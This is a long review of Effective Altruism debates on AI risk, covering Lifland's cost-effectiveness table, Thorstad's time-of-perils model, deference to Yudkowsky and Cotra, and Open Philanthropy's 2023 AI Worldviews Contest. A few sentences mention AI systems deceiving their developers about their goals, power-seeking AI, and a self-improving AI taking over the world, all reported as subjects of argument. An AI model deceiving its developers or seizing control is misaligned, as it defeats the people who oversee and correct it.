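AI work comes out twelve times cheaper than malaria nets. But Lifland thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he treated all the rows as roughly equal. He concluded that a donor who gives no weight to future people has no clear reason to put existential risk first.

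Some of the inputs are very weak. The AI figure depends on an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland added the assumption that the spending would last thirty years. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought the available grants would achieve substantially less. As one commenter noticed, the top row comes from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay rather than an estimate of actual costs, so it does not show that funders can find projects that good. Linch, who had made the proposal, replied that the figures could still be about right but had largely come from an afternoon's thinking.

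Another problem is that the nuclear row's cost estimate doesn't match the biological one. Lifland wanted to assume that money reduces both risks equally well, but he used $25 billion for each 1% of nuclear risk removed, while his $1,000 figure for biological risk implies about $2.4 billion. At $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 a life, the lowest cost in the table.

Other commenters raised points that mostly strengthen Lifland's conclusion. People alive today will grow old and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take far fewer years of life from them than the table implies. A commenter who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours expected the tens of billions of dollars likely to be spent on reducing existential risk over the coming decades to do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion. Scott Alexander, one of the writers Lifland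 was answering, questioned the whole exercise. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table, and that a consistent philosopher would also have to count the animal suffering that human extinction would end.

The judges gave Lifland an honourable mention for finding serious mistakes in an increasingly popular argument. They objected that his numbers were extremely rough and that he had made his points too strongly for such fragile evidence. This is fair, but it weakens his main point less than one might expect. He was disputing others' confidence that AI should come first regardless of one's views about future generations, and that confidence is hard to justify if nobody can estimate the costs to within a factor of ten. The table gives just as little support for ranking malaria nets above AI.

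### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Counting future people seems to settle the matter in favour of existential risk, since there could be so many of them. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed that it does so only with a further assumption. He started from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount v and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The value of the future is then:

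v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to r(1−f). The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival secures this century's v and then the same expected future again, which together are worth v + v(1−r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore:

f·r × v/r = f·v

The value of a proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on r, the size of that risk. If r = 0.2, a 10% cut (f = 0.1) raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r = 0.01, the same cut raises the chance only from 99% to 99.1%, but survival is worth 100v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but survival is worth less. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v.

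This is awkward for people who think that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens their case further, because lowering the risk by one point is worth v if it starts at 1%, but only 0.05v if it starts at 20%. Assuming that future centuries will be more valuable helps their case less than it might seem. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, the 10% cut is worth 1,990v at a constant risk of 1%, but 4.5v at 20%.

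Thorstad argued that when risk is high, reducing it has high value only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Surviving this century would then give humanity a chance at a very long future. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v, if the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
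|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be tiny. Thorstad did not think that settling space would achieve this. It would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord put the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century, and a colony on Mars would do little to stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth. Thorstad was also unconvinced by Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. He set aside the possibility that superintelligent AI, if it did not kill everyone, would make the world permanently safe. Many people who put AI first believe something like this, so his argument does not refute their position, but it shows how much that position depends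 on this belief.

The judges gave Thorstad an honourable mention, although they thought he had said too little about whether his assumptions were reasonable. They gave a separate $1,000 to the post's top comment for supplying those arguments. This was very probably the reply listed first under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Forum. Its writer thought the model's results depended mostly on the assumption that risk stays constant, even in the supposedly safe period. At a constant 0.01% a century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. But a larger population spread over more places should be harder to wipe out, and a richer one should spend more on staying alive. The writer allowed for one exception, a world in which any single person can destroy everything, so more people would mean more danger.

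The same commenter doubted that later centuries would be worth only about as much as the present one. Judging by the energy available from the sun alone, they might be worth more than a billion times as much. This may be the stronger objection. If every later century were worth a billion v, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80 million v even if the risk stayed at 20% per century, so its high value would not depend on a time of perils.

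Thorstad replied that humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely unless the risk keeps falling fast enough. He said this might well happen but somebody needed to explain why, and he invited the commenter to work out a model, such as one in which value grows quickly and then levels off. He later developed his own argument in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

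*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objected that the argument requires near certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk almost to zero. The table supports this. Somebody who gives only a 1% chance to the most favourable case, with two perilous centuries and then a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7v instead of 0.1v. A smaller final risk would raise this value further. Thorstad's arithmetic is correct, but it does not justify ignoring the far future. It does show that a high estimate of the danger is not enough to make safety work overwhelmingly valuable. That conclusion also requires a fairly optimistic view of what comes afterwards.

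### What EA organisations did next

Leading EA organisations have since moved further towards AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, though it would not take down its existing advice on other problems. One reason it gave was the real possibility of AGI by 2030.

EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, has more recently decided to close its Long-Term Future Fund and open a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. The old fund's managers had chosen to step back and thought closing it was the right way to respect the purposes people had donated for. The new fund will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, along with work such as forecasting and bringing people into the field. It will also consider effects of transformative AI other than global catastrophes. Its name refers to the technology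 instead of the long-term future, which doesn't settle Lifland's question of how much its donors need to care about people not yet born.

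## Entries on trusting a few forecasters

Few people in EA had the time or training to check a forecast like Cotra's line by line, so many relied on someone who had. This is often sensible, since a person with ten hours to judge a use of nanotechnology shouldn't spend them learning chemistry.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence if they copied one another. Suppose five forecasters each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a reader starts at even odds. If all five worked alone and agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1. If four of them copied the first, the odds are only 7 to 3. A reader who sees five matching answers can't tell which case this is. Economists call the copying case an information cascade, in which people follow those who spoke earlier and their agreement adds no new evidence.

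In October 2022, 91 users of the Forum and of LessWrong, a related discussion site, answered an open survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Sam Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, published the results in 2023. Respondents could name three people, and they named themselves and Cotra most, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky was in the next group, with Karnofsky and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is a poor guide to how common deference was. Still, the most heavily discussed entry on deference was about Yudkowsky, although respondents more often named Cotra, whose dates now look much too late.

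### Garfinkel's case against extra trust in Yudkowsky

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) argued, with six examples, that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. In April 2022 Yudkowsky had published an essay, "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The essay had a large effect on readers, although Garfinkel thought it contained no substantial new arguments.

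Two of the predictions were clearly wrong. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity unless somebody built a superintelligence first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team there to build an AI that surpassed humans, sometime between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010.

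Three more concern arguments that Garfinkel thought much weaker than Yudkowsky supposed:

- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find some deep insights and, with little computing power, write an AI that improves itself and soon takes over the world. His reasons included the size of the human genome, which fits in under a gigabyte, and the huge gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees despite their similar brains. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge.
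- By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time relied on a very sudden jump in AI abilities, which many researchers have since come to doubt.
- In 2016 Yudkowsky gave a central place to "coherence arguments", which start from the theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that this tells us little about how future AI systems will behave.

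The sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel warned that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He made no claims for his own record, and he noted that Yudkowsky had often warned against too much deference. He still put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and he thought it might well deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

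### Selected examples and youthful errors

A commenter on the LessWrong link-post asked why Garfinkel hadn't chosen his examples differently if he knew they were cherry-picked. Cherry-picking is a serious problem here because a list of misses gives no error rate. Someone with six bad forecasts out of eight could produce the same list as someone with six out of a hundred. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in EA.

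Habryka also compared the 1999 forecast to a high-school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had called his 2001 date only a guess. Garfinkel answered that people who write silly essays at school don't usually found an organisation and spend years trying to avert the catastrophe they predict. The old belief was also very similar to the new one, since in both cases Yudkowsky expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon, and this is a good reason to count the example. But both clear misses come from the same couple of years, so they don't support Garfinkel's later summary of his impression, that Yudkowsky was overconfident "at each stage" of his career.

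Yudkowsky had already disowned his work from before 2003. Habryka pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky discussed his early forecasts. In Habryka's reading, Yudkowsky admitted there that he had been badly wrong and had known nothing about cognitive biases or about putting probabilities on dates, and said he would not make the same mistakes again. One commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. That is true, but a forecaster deserves some credit for learning from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Habryka both still believed the arguments in the later examples. A critic can say those arguments are wrong, but can't fairly accuse Yudkowsky of failing to admit mistakes he doesn't think he made.

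Another commenter cited Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and held about the same view of the risk. Someone replied that MIRI was unlikely to have a director who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Soares may well have reached his view on his own, but an outsider can't treat his agreement as fully independent evidence.

Several people would have preferred to discuss the arguments directly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, recommended a post by Christiano that listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel agreed that it was more useful than his own post, but he thought non-experts would always rely partly on other people's judgement and needed to know about track records too.

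### How much the weights matter

Ngo also thought that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much, but he disliked the method. He argued that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, while cautious people avoid mistakes by never making bold claims. In his view, deference should help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and exact probabilities matter much less for that.

Shah replied that they matter a great deal to anyone handing out money. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction helps in only one future in 10,000. At 50% it helps in one of two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, but the work would still be ten times as valuable at 50% as at 95%.

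Ngo would not have adopted either figure whole. He imagined an organisation whose work is useful only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Halve Yudkowsky's confidence to correct for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is only about twice Ngo's own 10%. Shah called it a crazy way to compare projects, because hardly anything could then look more than about ten times as good as anything else. Ngo explained that he wanted people to divide resources among several worldviews and follow each one on the questions that matter most under it. Shah found this reasonable, but said that cutting one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the resources. So Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves also matters under Ngo's scheme.

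Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its main claim, that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop the one about coherence. The post still supports lowering Yudkowsky's probabilities somewhat, which many of his defenders did anyway. The basement story also looks less plausible now that the leading models depend on enormous amounts of computation. But to show that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than anyone else who has spent a long time studying AI risk, Garfinkel would have had to compare their records as well.

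Yudkowsky is still prominent. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no single text for critics to answer, though it has a central figure in him.

### Belfield, Ember and fergusq

Belfield worried about beliefs that whole groups of experts share. The physicist Leo Szilárd feared a German atomic bomb and in 1939 helped alert the American government. In 1942 Germany gave up any serious attempt to build one, but the American project continued. The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg believed in the late 1950s that the United States was falling behind in missiles, but in 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, about a tenth of the American number. Both men meant well and knew far more than the public did, but both were wrong about the arms race.

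Gavin Leech, who was on the panel that gave Belfield a second prize, liked the essay as a subtle way to make people think again. He said an apparent information cascade in AI-risk circles had been bothering him.

One answer to Belfield is that some races are real, and Szilárd could not have known in 1939 that Germany would give up on building a bomb. Belfield also chose his two stories because the experts were wrong, so, like Garfinkel's list, they don't show how often such fears are mistaken. They still make a good case for checking again later, because the bomb project continued after Szilárd's reason for wanting it was gone.

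Ember argued that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious ones and deserve similar doubt. A resemblance can reasonably lower a reader's initial estimate of the risk, but how much depends heavily on which past predictions are used for comparison. In the 1930s an atomic bomb also sounded like a fantasy believed by a few odd people. And a long list of failed prophecies of extinction is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. Ember made a stronger point in tracing Ord's 10% estimate mainly to one survey of AI researchers. If other people's estimates rest on the same survey, or on Ord, they should not count as separate evidence.

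fergusq objected to the way people talk about AI risk, and offered this as an explanation of negative feelings, not as a refutation. The reply is simple enough: an off-putting discussion can still be about a real danger. For an outsider who can't follow the technical arguments, though, the way people argue is some of the only evidence about whom to trust.

### Whether critics moved the funders

Open Philanthropy, whose views many people in EA copied, invited criticism of those views in 2023. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. All six leaned towards later dates or lower risk. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, so either the markets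 were wrong or transformative AI was not coming soon. David Wheaton argued that the chance of AI systems deceiving their developers about their goals was under 1% by default.

Alex Bates won a third prize for an estimate that split AI risk into stages and combined survey answers for each. Jaime Sevilla objected that Bates had treated the stages as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one stage is probably pessimistic about the others, so Sevilla would have calculated each person's total risk before averaging.

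When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft said he would not describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had judged them. He also said he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, since the contest was looking for the best challenges to the staff's views. But an entry could also have challenged those views by arguing that AI would arrive sooner. One commenter regretted the lack of attention to an essay by Hobbhahn, which argued that Cotra's dates were too late. It won no prize and had drawn one comment, though later events have fit it better than they have fit the essay on interest rates.

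### The charge reversed

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy, and EAs in Oxford in particular, had been too calm, had let bad forecasts control funding, and had promoted them over saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median timeline of about thirty years and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of several steps, a method Yudkowsky thinks can make almost anything look unlikely.

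He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He did not think it was enough that Open Philanthropy had tolerated them. He was also unimpressed that it had allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who grants a 10% chance that it will go down within a week.

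Insiders largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of the forecasts. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, Shah agreed that thirty years and 10% were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. Karnofsky, who had overseen its work on AI risk, had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060. He now put it above 50% by about 2031 and acknowledged that his earlier view might count as bad timelines.

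They denied that the forecasts had decided the grants. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought most of the AI safety money had funded work on scenarios where AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous than the forecasts implied, because many staff believed they could make more difference in those scenarios. Karnofsky had spent much time between 2016 and 2022 on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, since many of them wanted less policy work. Shah remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to share their own views with grantees, in case the grantees adopted them. Yudkowsky replied that researchers know what their funders want to hear.

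The charge against Oxford holds up least well. In 2017, Toby Ord ran an exercise with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre there. He reported in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034. Participants did not see each other's answers.

Yudkowsky's view gets some support from a commenter who recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. By this account, the speakers took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If this was common, outsiders were copying published numbers that were less alarming than what some insiders believed.

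Yudkowsky also suspected that professional forecasters had guessed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear, but the numbers don't fit that suspicion well. In 2022 a group of highly rated forecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. Their forecasts came from the tournament whose organisers received a separate $75,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for what Schukraft called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

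Yudkowsky's own dates are harder to judge. A commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a 2017 bet and a remark on Twitter, both partly jokes. That median would prove closer than Cotra's if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrives before about 2037, which looks likely on the evidence of late 2026. Yudkowsky said his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, but that if he had to name a direction, her dates were too late.

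He was right about that direction, and about what Open Philanthropy published. It is much less clear whether its forecasts determined how it spent its money, because the defence relies mostly on the memories of people who were involved, and nobody in the dispute counted grants by the timelines they assumed. Kokotajlo, who thought highly of Cotra's report, had replaced her inputs with his own and got a median of about 2030. Because the same method could give 2030 or 2050, Yudkowsky concluded that the result came from intuition. Kokotajlo admitted that intuition played a central part, but said that working through the model had changed his intuitions.
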